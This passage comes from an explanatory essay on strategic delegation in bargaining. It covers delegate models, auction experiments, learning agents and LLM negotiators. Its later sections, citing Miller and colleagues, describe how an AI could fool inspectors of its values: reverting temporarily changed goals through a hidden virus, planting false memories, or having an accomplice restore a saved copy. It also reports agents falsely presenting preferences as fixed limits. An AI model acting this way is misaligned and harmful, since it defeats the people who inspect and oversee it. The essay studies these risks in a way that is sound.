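| **Principals negotiate in person** | none sent | 0.90 | 1.340 |
| **Weak delegation** | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.327 |
| **Strong delegation** | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.223 |

With weak delegation, the principals lose about a fifth of what they would gain by negotiating in person. Neither can end up worse off than without talks, because each could negotiate in person and be sure of at least the no-talks outcome. With strong delegation, both end up worse off than without talks.

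Strong delegation does more damage because it gives the delegate a threat. If the talks failed, a delegate with a θ of 0.5 would spend only 50% of the nation's resources on the public good, while the principal would spend 80%. This would hurt the neighbour, so its delegate makes larger concessions to reach a deal.

If the first nation sends such a delegate with full authority while the second principal negotiates in person, the first nation spends about 0.69 on the public good and the second about 0.92 under the Nash rule. The first principal's utility rises from 1.34 to 1.38, and the second's falls to 1.10. If the second principal also sends a delegate with a θ of 0.5, each principal's utility is 1.22. Each principal does better by sending the delegate, whatever the other does, and Segendorff compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma.

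These delegates have more sharply curved utility functions than their principals, which is a disadvantage when the parties divide grain under the Nash rule. But here the delegate's threat and its reluctance to give up health care outweigh that disadvantage.

A principal who changed her own values would be in the same position as a strong delegate, because she would act on her new values if the talks failed. If her θ became 0.5 while her neighbour kept the original values, she would still gain as judged by her original values. If both principals changed this way, both would lose.

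### Who grants the authority, and who loses

In *Delegation of Bargaining and Power* (Segendorff, 1998), each principal decides how much influence the delegate will have over the nation's spending if bargaining breaks down. In equilibrium, both principals give their delegates full authority, even though both prefer weak delegation. Once a principal has a delegate who cares less about the public good, extra authority strengthens the threat, so the principal's own nation spends less on the public good and the neighbour spends more. If the principals fix the amount of authority first, as a constitution might, they still choose delegates who care less about the public good than they do.

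At least one principal always does worse in equilibrium than if both had negotiated in person. The Nash rule already gives the principals an outcome that is efficient by their own values, so sending delegates can't make both better off. Segendorff cites a similar result by Jones for two principals dividing two private goods.

The losses can be very uneven. Suppose the first principal has a θ of 0.3, and no citizen of either nation has a θ above 1. If the second principal has a θ of 0.2, the delegates have θs of 0.69 and 0.58, and both principals are worse off than with no talks. If the second principal has a θ of 0.7, the delegates have θs of 0.7 and 1, and the first principal does better than with no talks, while the second still does worse. If the second principal has a θ of 0.9, the delegates are the same, and the first principal does better than if both principals had negotiated in person.

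The second principal loses in these last two cases because, unlike the first, she already cares so little about the public good that she can't find a delegate much tougher than herself. Someone designing a negotiation therefore can't assume that the party with the more extreme values will benefit most from delegation.

### Climate delegates

Economists have applied the same reasoning to climate policy. *Strategic Delegation and International Permit Markets* (Habla and Winkler, 2016) models two governments that decide whether to link their markets for emission permits. Each government then appoints a delegate, such as an environment minister, to decide how many permits to issue. Each delegate responds to what the other is likely to do, but the two don't negotiate.

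Each government chooses a delegate who cares no more about climate damage than it does, and often less. In this model, an extra tonne of emissions does more harm when total emissions are higher, so if one country issues more permits, the other has a reason to issue fewer. A country can therefore shift some of the emission cuts to its neighbour by appointing a delegate who cares less about climate damage. Linking the permit markets strengthens this incentive because a country can sell its extra permits abroad. As a result, governments may reject a link that would have benefited both if they had set the number of permits themselves.

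In *The Political Economy of Negotiating International Carbon Markets*, Arvaniti and Habla (2021) let delegates negotiate total emissions and each country's permits under the Nash rule. The delegates keep their authority if the talks fail, as in strong delegation. The principals, who may be governments or voters, again choose delegates who care less about climate damage than they do. The principal who suffers less from emissions may send someone who gives little or no weight to the damage.

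Under the cost and damage functions that economists usually assume for climate agreements, total emissions are still lower than without cooperation. But one of the principals may lose overall, partly because of what its country pays for permits. Arvaniti and Habla estimate that a carbon market between any two of China, the EU and the US would not benefit both partners, because their costs of cutting emissions differ too much, although their marginal damages from emissions are similar. Fixed national caps without trading would benefit both partners, because countries could not sell permits and so would have less reason to send a lax delegate.

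These are theoretical results, and it is hard to know how often governments appoint people for this reason. Habla and Winkler interpret the EU's choice of climate commissioner in 2014 as a strong signal to other countries, because his family had been involved in the oil industry. But ordinary party politics could also have led to the same appointment.

### Contracts that support cooperation

Delegates can make both sides better off if the principals would have wasted something on their own. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved that when players act through delegates whose contracts everyone knows, every efficient outcome of the original game can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with delegates. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if it doesn't rely on threats or promises that a player would have no reason to carry out when the time came.

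To see how a contract can help, suppose each delegate sees both contracts and then chooses to be soft or tough. The principals' payoffs are the same as for the two nations: 1.34 each if both delegates are soft, 1.22 each if both are tough, and, if only one is tough, 1.38 for its principal and 1.10 for the other. One principal offers a bonus that rises with the principal's payoff up to 1.34 and then stays flat. Its delegate gains nothing by being tough against a soft rival, but will still be tough against a tough one, because 1.22 earns a larger bonus than 1.10. If the other principal sends a delegate who is always tough, that principal gets 1.22 when it could have had 1.34.

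If both principals offer this bonus, cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual toughness is also an equilibrium, because neither delegate gains by becoming soft alone. The theorem goes further than this example and shows that suitable contracts can remove the bad equilibrium.

Besides open contracts, it requires principals who can choose from a broad class of payment schemes and delegates who care only about their pay, as Segendorff explains. In Segendorff's model, delegates earn a fixed wage and care about the policy itself, so principals can influence the talks only by choosing different people or giving them different authority. Secrecy can weaken the effect of a contract, since a rival can't respond to terms it doesn't know. Renegotiation may be less of a problem. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* shows that two competing firms can revise their managers'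 contracts before making them public and still reach the highest joint profit.

The theorem doesn't determine which efficient outcome the parties will choose. If they are dividing 100 units of grain, a 90–10 split is as efficient as an equal one, so the principals can still fight over the split when they write the contracts. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* considers a more cautious approach, in which the principals change their delegates' aims only in ways that guarantee every principal at least as good a result as before. They don't need to estimate the probabilities of how the delegates will play. However, under some assumptions about the delegates, finding such a change is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all large cases.

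### Delegates in the laboratory

Experiments confirm that delegates can cause talks to fail. *Bargaining through agents* (Schotter, Zheng and Snyder, 2000) compared bargaining face to face with bargaining through agents. The parties had different information about the value and cost of what they were trading. In the basic version with agents, a principal had two minutes alone with the agent to discuss strategy and set a binding limit before the agents met to bargain. According to *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022), talks failed 6 per cent of the time when people bargained face to face and about 15 per cent when they used agents.

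How agents were paid had little effect on how often talks failed. A commission gave agents a reason to seek a better price, while a fixed fee didn't. Principals who paid a fixed fee made up for this by setting tighter limits. These limits were the main cause of failure, much like high breakdown values in the grain example. In a version that gave principals four chances to consult their agents, the side with an agent won an even larger share.

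Whether an agent is worthwhile depends on both the share the agent wins and how often deals succeed. If the success rate falls from 94 to 85 per cent, a principal who would have received half the value of each deal without an agent must now receive more than 55 per cent to come out ahead, even before paying the agent.

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, tested delegates in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The delegates had a financial incentive to win more for their principals. Proposers received a larger share when a delegate made the offer, whether they had to use one or chose to. This is surprising if delegates help only by making a commitment credible, since a proposer in this game can already make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

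Responders who used a delegate received a smaller share when the proposer did not observe their arrangement with the delegate. Proposers thought such a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer, so appointing a delegate to appear tougher may have the opposite effect.

The proposer's advantage may depend on the delegate's incentives. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* reports a further experiment, in which the delegates had no stake in the result. Adding such a delegate didn't by itself make proposers greedier. On average, they asked their delegates to offer about half the money, whether their instructions were binding or only a suggestion. Responders' minimum acceptable offers were also similar across the versions.

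People also seem to use commitments less aggressively than theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) let some responders commit in advance to rejecting certain offers. This gave them the same incentives as a proposer in an ultimatum game, but they demanded less than proposers did. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* found that people playing the owners of competing firms rarely chose the aggressive pay contract that theory predicted. The equilibrium calculations may therefore overstate how extreme a delegate most people would choose.

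### When a softer delegate does better

A tough delegate helps when rivals respond by giving way, but a principal may do better with a softer delegate if rivals respond by becoming tough as well. Economists call the parties' choices strategic substitutes if each side does less when the other does more, and strategic complements if each side does more when the other does. Habla and Winkler cite work by Hattori on environmental policy, in which voters elect politicians less green than themselves when countries' policies are substitutes and greener ones when the policies are complements.

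For example, suppose two countries tax pollution from factories that can move across the border. If one country raises its tax, the other can raise its own with less risk of losing factories. Roelfsema found that voters who care enough about the environment may then choose a politician who cares even more. This result does not hold for greenhouse gases, which harm both countries equally wherever the factories are.

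A soft delegate can also help a party get into a coalition. Suppose a proposer needs the support of one of two other parties to pass a division of 100 units. A's delegate will accept no less than 40 and B's no less than 30, so the proposer gives B 30 and A nothing. If A had sent a delegate who would accept 29, A would have received 29. This can trigger a contest, because B can respond with a delegate who accepts 28, and the proposer benefits from each further cut. Habla and Winkler cite Harstad's finding that conservative delegates strengthen a jurisdiction's bargaining position, while progressive ones are more likely to be included in majority coalitions. Which kind a principal should send depends on the design of the political system.

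*Delegation with complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) compared both kinds of game in the laboratory. When the choices were complements, principals might have gained by giving their delegates incentives to cooperate, but they didn't do so. The delegates still cooperated more than the equilibrium predicted, so the principals may have had little need for such incentives.

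## Software agents under truthful rules

Companies that advertise online usually enter a value or a budget on a website, and a program bids for them in thousands of auctions. The program is a delegate, and a company can give it values different from its own just by entering a false number.

A truthful rule should remove the reward for changing one's values or appointing a delegate to win a larger share, but the proof assumes that rivals' reports stay the same. If the rivals also use software that learns from experience, their reports will depend on how the first delegate behaves.

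In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied this as a game between users. Each user reports their preferences to their own agent, truthfully or not. The agents then play the same game against each other many times, and each user receives the long-run average payoff, measured by their true preferences.

The agents minimise regret. An agent's regret is the amount by which the best single action, chosen with hindsight, would have beaten what the agent actually did:

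$$R_i = \max_b \sum_t u_i(b, a_{-i}^t) - \sum_t u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t)$$

Here $a_i^t$ is the agent's action in round *t*, $a_{-i}^t$ the other agents' actions, and $u_i$ the payoff according to the user's instructions. The average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time. Such an agent takes its rivals' actions as given and never tries to reward or punish them. But its user knows that the rival agents are learning and can influence them through the instructions they give their own agent.

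### Two firms and their costs

In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, two firms make the same product at a cost of 1/2 per unit. If they produce $q_1$ and $q_2$, the price is $1 - q_1 - q_2$. Each firm tells its agent what a unit costs, and the agents learn how much to produce.

| | First firm produces | Second firm produces | Price | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
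| **Both report 1/2** | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| **Only the first reports 3/8** | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| **Both report 2/5** | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

An agent given a cost of 3/8 produces more. On its own, this would hurt the firm, because the extra output lowers the price. But the rival's agent responds by producing less, and the first firm's profit rises by an eighth. No other report would earn it more against an honest rival. When each firm chooses its most profitable report given the other's, both report 2/5, and each earns 28 per cent less than if both had been honest.

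The firms are in the same position as two nations that both send tough delegates. But secrecy does not protect the firms, because a learning agent only needs to observe how much the other firm produces.

Honest reports are an equilibrium in this market only if one firm would produce nothing anyway or if both firms have no costs (the model doesn't allow negative ones). A firm with much lower costs than its rival can sometimes drive the rival out of the market by understating its own costs, which leaves it at least as well off as it would be under honest reports.

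The same result holds without money. Suppose two herders share a pasture, each animal yields less as the combined herd grows, and each animal takes a fixed amount of work. The arithmetic is the same, so a herder gains by telling their agent that the work is lighter than it is, but both herders lose if both do this.

### Giving up the best action

Honesty is a dominant choice under a truthful rule, but Kolumbus and Nisan show that a user may gain by instructing an agent to give up a dominant choice. Suppose a user's payoffs are:

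| | Rival plays left | Rival plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **User's agent plays top** | 1 | 3 |
| **User's agent plays bottom** | 2 | 4 |

Bottom always pays the user 1 more than top, so an honestly instructed agent learns to play bottom. The rival does best by playing left against bottom and right against top, so its agent learns to play left, and the user gets 2. If the user falsely tells the agent that playing top against left is worth 5, the agent plays top half the time. The rival's agent then plays right three quarters of the time, and the user gets 3 on average.

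If the rival also adjusts its instructions, the agents move close to top and right. The user still gets about 3, and both users do better than if they had been honest. In games like matching pennies, where one side wants the actions to match and the other wants them to differ, either user can gain by being the only one to misinstruct an agent. If both do so in equilibrium, they get exactly what they would have gotten by being honest.

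### Auctions between learning agents

The two bakers' market stall was sold in a second-price auction, where the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) simulated a long series of these auctions between two agents whose users valued the item at 1 and 0.5. The agents started by trying all bids about equally often, then shifted towards those that had earned more. The agent with the higher value won almost every time, as it should, but it paid about 0.27 on average, compared with the 0.5 it would have paid against a truthful rival.

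The price is low because the weaker agent is indifferent among low bids. At first, the stronger agent sometimes bids below 0.5, so the weaker agent wins a few auctions, mostly with its higher bids. The stronger agent soon learns to bid above 0.5 every time. From then on, the weaker agent earns nothing whether it bids 0.5, 0.3 or zero, so it doesn't learn to prefer any of these bids. It keeps bidding across the range from 0 to 0.5, slightly favoring high bids because of its early wins. Bidding 0.5 is never worse than bidding less, but it would be better only if the stronger agent bid low again.

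A user can exploit this by exaggerating. Suppose the bakers, who value the stall at 10 and 8, bid for it every week through agents like these. If the small baker tells its agent the true value, it always loses. If it says the stall is worth 20, the auction becomes the simulated one with every number multiplied by 20. The small baker then wins every week and pays about 5.4 on average, for an average gain of about 2.6.

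In the earlier example, the small baker came to crave the stall and lost 2 by its original values, because the large baker kept bidding 10. Against a learning agent, a strong enough craving would leave the small baker better off by those values. Checking the small baker's values would not prevent this, and the stall would go every week to the baker who originally valued it less.

Larger exaggerations lower the price further, because the stronger agent then spends less time bidding in the range where its rival could win. If both users choose their instructions strategically, there are many equilibria, in which one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other can report anything up to a limit somewhat below twice the winner's true value.

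In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. This rule isn't truthful, since someone who bids their full value gains nothing by winning. Yet users of learning agents do best by telling the agents their true values. The winning agent has a reason to try lower bids, and if it drops below the rival's value, the rival's agent can win at a profit. The losing agent therefore keeps learning, and the price settles near that agent's full value. If the small baker exaggerated its value, it would pay about 10 for a stall worth 8.

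Kolumbus and Nisan proved this for two agents that rarely choose actions with a poor record, provided their bids settle into a stable pattern. The result doesn't extend to every first-price auction. With two advertising slots and two users who value them equally, one user does best to exaggerate as much as possible and the other to understate somewhat. The seller then gets 11 per cent of the total value, compared with 31 per cent when both are honest.

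Agents can also learn to bid truthfully in a second-price auction. Kolumbus and Nisan cite earlier research in which they did so after all of them had bid at random for a long time. A weaker agent that wins often enough during the random bidding can discover that bidding its full value is best.

Users can also influence rival agents by paying them. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) gives an example in which two agents learn to defect and each user gets 1/3. One user then has their agent pay the other slightly more than 1/3 whenever it cooperates. The other agent learns to cooperate, which raises the payer's average to almost 5/3 and leaves the other user slightly better off. In second-price auctions, such payments can let the bidders keep almost everything and leave the seller with almost nothing. Users of learning agents can therefore set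 a payment policy to get a result similar to the bakers', who needed a deal in which one of them changed its values.

### Automated bidding for advertisements

Many advertisers give their bidding program a limit instead of a value, such as a total budget or a target for the average cost per sale. The program then buys as much as it can within that limit. In *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2024) asked whether advertisers should report these limits honestly.

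In their example, A has a budget of 20 and B has a budget of 49, and they compete for four advertising slots in second-price auctions. Each program multiplies its user's values by a constant and bids the result.

| Slot | Worth to A | Worth to B | Bids if A reports 20 | Bids if A reports 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2.1 | 1 | A 1.5, B 0.9 | A 2.1, B 0.2 |
| **2** | 40 | 20 | A 28, B 18.2 | A 40, B 4.3 |
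| **3** | 30 | 25 | A 21, B 22.8 | A 30, B 5.4 |
| **4** | 20 | 100 | A 14, B 91 | A 20, B 21.7 |

If A reports honestly, it can end up with slots 1 and 2, which are worth 42.1 and cost it 19.1. If it reports half its budget, it can also win slot 3, for a total value of 72.1 at a total cost of 10. B's program can't win slot 3 back, because A's bids on slots 3 and 4 add up to 50, just over B's budget.

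Alimohammadi and colleagues studied advertisers who want as much value as their budget or cost target allows. They found that in both first-price and second-price auctions, these advertisers can sometimes gain by misreporting that limit. The same is true of any auction that treats bidders alike, gives the same result when every bid rises by the same factor, and is truthful for bidders who care about value minus price.

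They also found exceptions. Reporting values honestly is optimal in a first-price auction if each program has to bid the same multiple of its user's values on every slot, although advertisers might then split a campaign into several with different limits. Two advertisers also have less incentive to misreport when their values for the slots are closely aligned, so that they compete hard for every slot.

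An honest report has more than one equilibrium, which weakens the example of A and B. A could also win the first three slots after reporting 20, if B's bids were twice those in the last column. A would pay its whole budget of 20, which it doesn't mind. Liaw and Zhu (2025) object in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* that the earlier standard compares the worst result of an honest report with the best result of a false one. They instead compare the worst results of the two reports with each other, and do the same for the best results.

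By either comparison, second-price auctions reward honesty about cost targets for any number of advertisers if their programs can bid freely on each slot, and for two advertisers if each program has to use a constant multiple. Liaw and Zhu consider only reports below the true target, because a higher one could make the program overspend. Their proof doesn't cover budgets like A's. Even with cost targets, an advertiser might misreport if it expected the false report to move the programs from a bad equilibrium to a good one.

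### Language models as bargainers

Users of language models, the programs behind chatbots, can describe a delegate's aims in ordinary words. Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, gave models different personas, meaning characters described in their instructions, and had them negotiate 1,737 sales. The item cost the seller 40, and the buyer would pay at most 60. These were the average prices for some of the personas:

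| Persona | Price when selling | Price when buying |
|---|---|---|
| **Competitive** | 56.0 | 46.4 |
| **Desperate** | 47.5 | 46.7 |
| **None** | 47.5 | 51.0 |
| **Altruistic** | 43.6 | 52.3 |

A competitive seller got more than twice as much above cost as a seller without a persona. Acting desperate helped buyers almost as much as being competitive, but it did not help sellers. Average selling prices also varied by model, from 40.1 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 55.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may respond to personas differently.

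An experiment with real goods found much less benefit from tough instructions. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees and made 186 deals in the version that counted. Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't buy for less. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that difference was explained by their having told their agents to ask for about $26 more. They may have gained by overstating to their own agents how much they valued their items, or they may have owned better things. The stronger of two models sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, against a median price of $12.

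Results from other experiments are also mixed. In *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote instructions for buying and selling agents. The agents' results varied at least as much as those of human negotiators and depended on who had written the instructions. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), one agent asked another for money in 1,049 games. Which agent held the money explained about half the variation in the amount transferred, and which agent asked explained about 2 per cent. Rewording the request made no real difference, though the holders had been told to keep the money.

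Personas can also outweigh payoffs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. In scenarios where polluting paid best, agents with role descriptions almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when they could see every payoff. When agents had no role descriptions but could see the payoffs, two of the four models tested reached it 65 to 90 per cent of the time. But Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, tried 20 personas in a repeated game about trust and found that two of four small models cooperated throughout most sessions. Both sides cooperated in about 74 per cent of all rounds.

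A persona may change only an agent's manner, so these results don't show the effect of changing the values an agent acts on. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave agents numerical weights for the parts of a deal. The agents could work out what the other side wanted, but their final agreements depended more on the opening offers than on the weights. A principal using agents like these may win more by changing the opening offer than by changing the agent's values.

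A language model may also bargain as if it had tougher values than its principal without being told to. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), agents opened more aggressively when their user was present, and made smaller concessions in six of seven games. They presented flexible preferences as fixed limits in 17 per cent of runs with the user present, compared with 3 per cent without. One agent told the other side that a target was "non-negotiable", although its user had described it as "not a hard minimum".

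### Division without money

The auction results also apply to some divisions without money, because a winner can give up something other than money. Suppose two research groups bid for time on a shared computer, and the winner must wait as many hours as the loser bid. The losing agent is again indifferent among low bids, so a group can gain by exaggerating to its own agent.

If a rule splits every parcel evenly or draws lots for equally valued slices, the average value of a party's share doesn't depend on anyone's report, so a party gains nothing on average by influencing a rival's agent.

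The rule of Chen and colleagues for all-or-nothing tastes is less secure. In their example with three parties, one party wants only the leftmost 0.1 of the cake. If its agent reports that it wants the leftmost 0.2, the party can still get everything it wants, provided the small part of the reported piece that it doesn't receive lies outside the leftmost 0.1. The agent then has no reason to return to the honest report, although the false one leaves the other two parties with less. This resembles the losing bidder's indifference, but none of these papers tests whether a user could exploit it.

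The experiments with language models are further from division without money. Most involve a price or a transfer of money, and none gives an agent a false valuation of several resources and then applies a fixed division rule. A designer could run that test fairly easily before letting such agents claim resources, first giving a false valuation to one agent and then to every party's agent.

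## Whether others can see the change and trust it to last

Learning agents can have thousands of rounds to find out how a rival behaves. But parties that divide something only once have to know about a rival's new values or tough delegate before they make an offer. They may also want to know whether those values will outlast the division.

Suppose a proposer offers a responder some part of 100 units of grain, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. The responder would accept almost anything, but sends a delegate who refuses less than 40. The proposer offers 40 if it knows this, but otherwise it may offer 5, which the delegate refuses. If the proposer thinks the delegate has probability *p* of refusing less than 40, and otherwise would accept almost any offer, then offering 40 brings the proposer 60 and offering almost nothing brings it about 100(1 − *p*) on average, so it offers 40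 only if *p* is above 0.4.

Rivals need to know less when a rule divides the resources by verified values. Whoever runs the rule has to see that a party's values have changed, but the party may prefer to hide the change from everyone else. In the two-region market, B gained by moving its values close to A's, and A could have responded only if it had noticed.

### Hidden contracts

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that a contract can't commit a delegate if the rival never sees it. He assumed everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of employing a delegate, and that principal and delegate feel the same way about income and effort. Because a hidden contract doesn't affect what the rival does, the principal can do no better than to have the delegate act as the principal would have. The Nash equilibrium outcomes are therefore the same with and without delegates.

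Katz added that these conditions usually fail. A principal who can't watch her delegate work may pay a commission just to make the delegate try harder. A rival who knows such commissions are common might guess, without reading the contract, that low offers won't satisfy the delegate.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, found another way for a hidden contract to matter. In their example, a low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and a high offer reverses these amounts. The responder can pay to hire a delegate. The proposer sees the delegate but not the contract, which rewards the delegate either for refusing low offers or for accepting any offer. A high offer makes sense only if the proposer is at least 80 per cent sure that the contract rewards refusing low offers.

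This game has two kinds of equilibrium. In the first, hiring a delegate wouldn't convince the proposer, so the responder doesn't do it. In the second, the responder hires a tough delegate and receives the high offer. Koçkesen and Ok consider the first kind implausible, because nobody would pay for a delegate who accepts the same $1 they could have accepted themselves. A proposer who reasons this way takes the hiring as evidence of toughness. Rivals who see an AI edit its goals, but can't see the result, could similarly infer that it has become tougher, since it presumably expected to gain from the edit.

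In the laboratory, however, Fershtman and Gneezy found that proposers offered less when they couldn't see a responder's arrangement with a delegate. A principal who relies on a rival to infer such an arrangement is therefore taking a risk. In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) found that the benefit of a hidden delegate depends on whether the principal uses incentives or direct instructions, whether the game may repeat, and how likely the rival is to find out.

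Hidden contracts can also help both sides. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* studies games in which two players move in turn and both can hire delegates. Delegation can then produce any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game that gives each player more than they could guarantee themselves, including outcomes both prefer to the one they would have reached by playing in person.

Announcing a delegate does little to prove that the delegate is making the decision. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an ultimatum experiment in which proposers could hand the decision to a third party, or make it themselves and blame the third party. Responders couldn't check who had decided, and a significant number of proposers falsely claimed to have delegated.

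Miller and colleagues suggest several ways for an AI to prove what it wants. It could show others its code, or rewrite the code so that its goals are easier to read. A group of AIs could also submit to a program that examines all of them and publishes only their utility functions. An agent's actions will reveal some information anyway, especially if its code is spread over light years and its parts struggle to coordinate a deception. But an agent might show a change to one neighbour and hide it from the rest, so a designer with many claimants can't assume they have all seen the same thing.

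### Inspections that are sometimes wrong

A visible commitment might lose its benefit if there is even a small chance that others misread it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the other player observes the move with slight noise.

Suppose the responder must give up 5 units to become tough, and an inspection identifies its type correctly 99 per cent of the time. If the proposer is certain that the responder has become tough, it will dismiss a contrary report as an error and offer 40 units anyway. The responder could then keep the 5 units by staying as it was. The proposer can foresee this, so its certainty was unjustified. If the proposer is certain that the responder hasn't changed, it will dismiss any report of toughness, so becoming tough gains the responder nothing.

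Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this result depends on ruling out random choices. The grain example also has an equilibrium in which the responder becomes tough about 98.5 per cent of the time. The proposer offers 40 whenever the inspection indicates toughness, and about 87 per cent of the time when it doesn't. The responder expects about 35 after its cost, almost exactly what it would get under a perfect inspection.

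It isn't clear which equilibrium real parties would reach. Schlag (2001) examined many kinds of processes by which players might learn or evolve, and found that almost all allow the equilibrium in which moving first brings no advantage. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* describes an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's that differed in signal quality. The behavior of experienced players did not support Bagwell's prediction.

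A small fee for observing the other party's values can do as much damage as noise in the observation. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) showed that in many standard games, if the second player has to pay even a little to observe the first player's action, both get the same payoffs as if the action were invisible. A proposer who already feels sure what an inspection would find has no reason to pay for one, and if the responder expects this, it has no reason to change its values. A designer who wants the parties to know each other's values would probably do better to publish inspection results than to sell them.

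### Delegates nobody can read

A principal can also gain by making its delegate's preferences hard for others to judge. Konrad and Thum (2020), in *Equilibrium opacity in ultimatum‐offer bargaining*, studied buyers and sellers who know each other's valuations but send delegates with uncertain preferences. On average, each delegate has the same valuation as its principal.

Suppose a field is worth 100 to a buyer and nothing to its seller. The seller names a price, which the buyer can only accept or refuse. If the buyer comes in person, the seller asks for 100. If the buyer sends a delegate who is equally likely to be willing to pay 70 or 130, the seller can ask for 70 and be sure of a sale, or ask for 130 and get 65 on average. The seller therefore asks for 70, and the buyer gains 30.

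Too much uncertainty about the delegate's limit hurts the buyer. If the limit is equally likely to be 60 or 140, the seller does better by asking for 140, which brings it 70 on average. The buyer then either gets nothing or pays 140 for a field worth 100. In this example, the buyer does best when the two limits are just under 33.3 above and below its own valuation.

If the seller can verify the delegate's limit, it asks for exactly that amount, either 70 or 130. The buyer then gains 30 half the time and loses 30 half the time, so it gains nothing on average. Delegates would pass an inspection that checked only whether they resembled their principals on average, but the buyer would still profit from the seller's uncertainty about the limit.

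*Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision* (Lamprecht and Thum, 2022) presents a version of this idea in which the uncertainty is about how much a politician would personally lose by accepting a deal, for example through damage to their career. Voting records and earlier negotiations gradually reveal this, so a newcomer without a track record can be an advantage. Arvaniti and Habla describe the opposite approach, in which a government appoints someone with a well-known agenda to show that it has little to gain from the talks. Their examples are two of Donald Trump's nominees for environmental posts, one of them a coal industry lobbyist.

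When both sides can send hard-to-read delegates, Konrad and Thum find many equilibria. In a large set of them, the uncertainty doesn't make a sale less likely, and the buyer does better than without delegates. Lamprecht and Thum point out that talks can fail in other equilibria. In their own model of a public good, the parties always reach a deal, but they provide too little of the good because the offer has to satisfy a delegate who may have high costs.

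Uncertainty about parties' values is hard to maintain if they can choose to reveal them. Suppose each responder has a minimum of 0, 20 or 40 units of grain and refuses any offer below it. Those with a minimum of 40 have reason to prove it. Anyone who then stays silent must have a minimum of 0 or 20, so those at 20 reveal theirs too, and silence comes to mean 0. Miller and colleagues describe a defender whose castle is equally likely to be strong or weak. If everyone knows the defender can't lie, silence reveals that the castle is weak, and the attacker destroys it. If everyone knows the defender can lie, the attacker stays unsure and only raids the fields around it. A claimant with weak bargaining values may therefore want to remain unreadable, because voluntary inspection would expose it almost as surely as compulsory inspection.

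### Changes that come undone

A party may plan to change its values, collect its share and then change back. It is sincere during the division, so others who inspect its current values will find nothing false. But the plan amounts to lying, because the party ends up with its original values and the share that a lie about them would have won.

Changing back makes some otherwise unprofitable changes profitable. In the two-region market, B loses by its original values if it permanently switches from wanting timber to wanting cattle on region X. If it switches back before clearing any land for cattle, its share is worth 0.625, compared with 0.5 if it had never changed.

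The main obstacle to reversing the change is the changed party itself. Once B wants cattle, it would see a return to wanting timber as a loss and resist it, for the same reason that agents usually protect their goals. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest that the reversal would have to be involuntary, for example through a computer virus that an AI hides near its own code before it changes.

Their paper opens with a story about an AI that has given up wanting only paperclips. The AI remembers no such virus, but realises that its earlier self could have planted false memories, so it spends considerable computing power searching for one. It also briefly considers destroying itself to avoid becoming a paperclip maximiser again, but decides the danger is too small.

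These precautions use up part of what the party won, and suspicion may reduce what others give it. For example, an agent could raise its share from 0.2 to 0.5 by giving half its weight to new goals, which would leave 0.25 for the old one. If it uses a tenth of its share to look for hidden mechanisms, the old goal gets 0.225. If doubts about its sincerity also reduce its share to 0.44, the old goal gets 0.198, slightly less than the 0.2 it had before the change.

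A good record does little to remove such doubts. Someone who breaks a promise usually loses the trust of future partners, but Miller and colleagues note that an agent able to edit itself could regain trust by doing so again. It therefore has less to lose by cheating, so others rely less on its reputation. They may also distrust an agent whose first edit included protections for its original goal, since a later edit could more easily remove the goals it adopted to please them.

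An AI could also save a copy of itself before changing its values, then have an accomplice restore the copy after it has collected its share. The changed version might not know about the plan, in which case even a perfect reading of its mind wouldn't uncover it. Deleting one copy in front of witnesses doesn't prove that there are no others. But the restored version gains nothing unless someone gives it control of the resources, and the changed version would want to keep them. An inspector should therefore find out who controls the machines and accounts, as well as what the current version wants.

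### Principals who renegotiate

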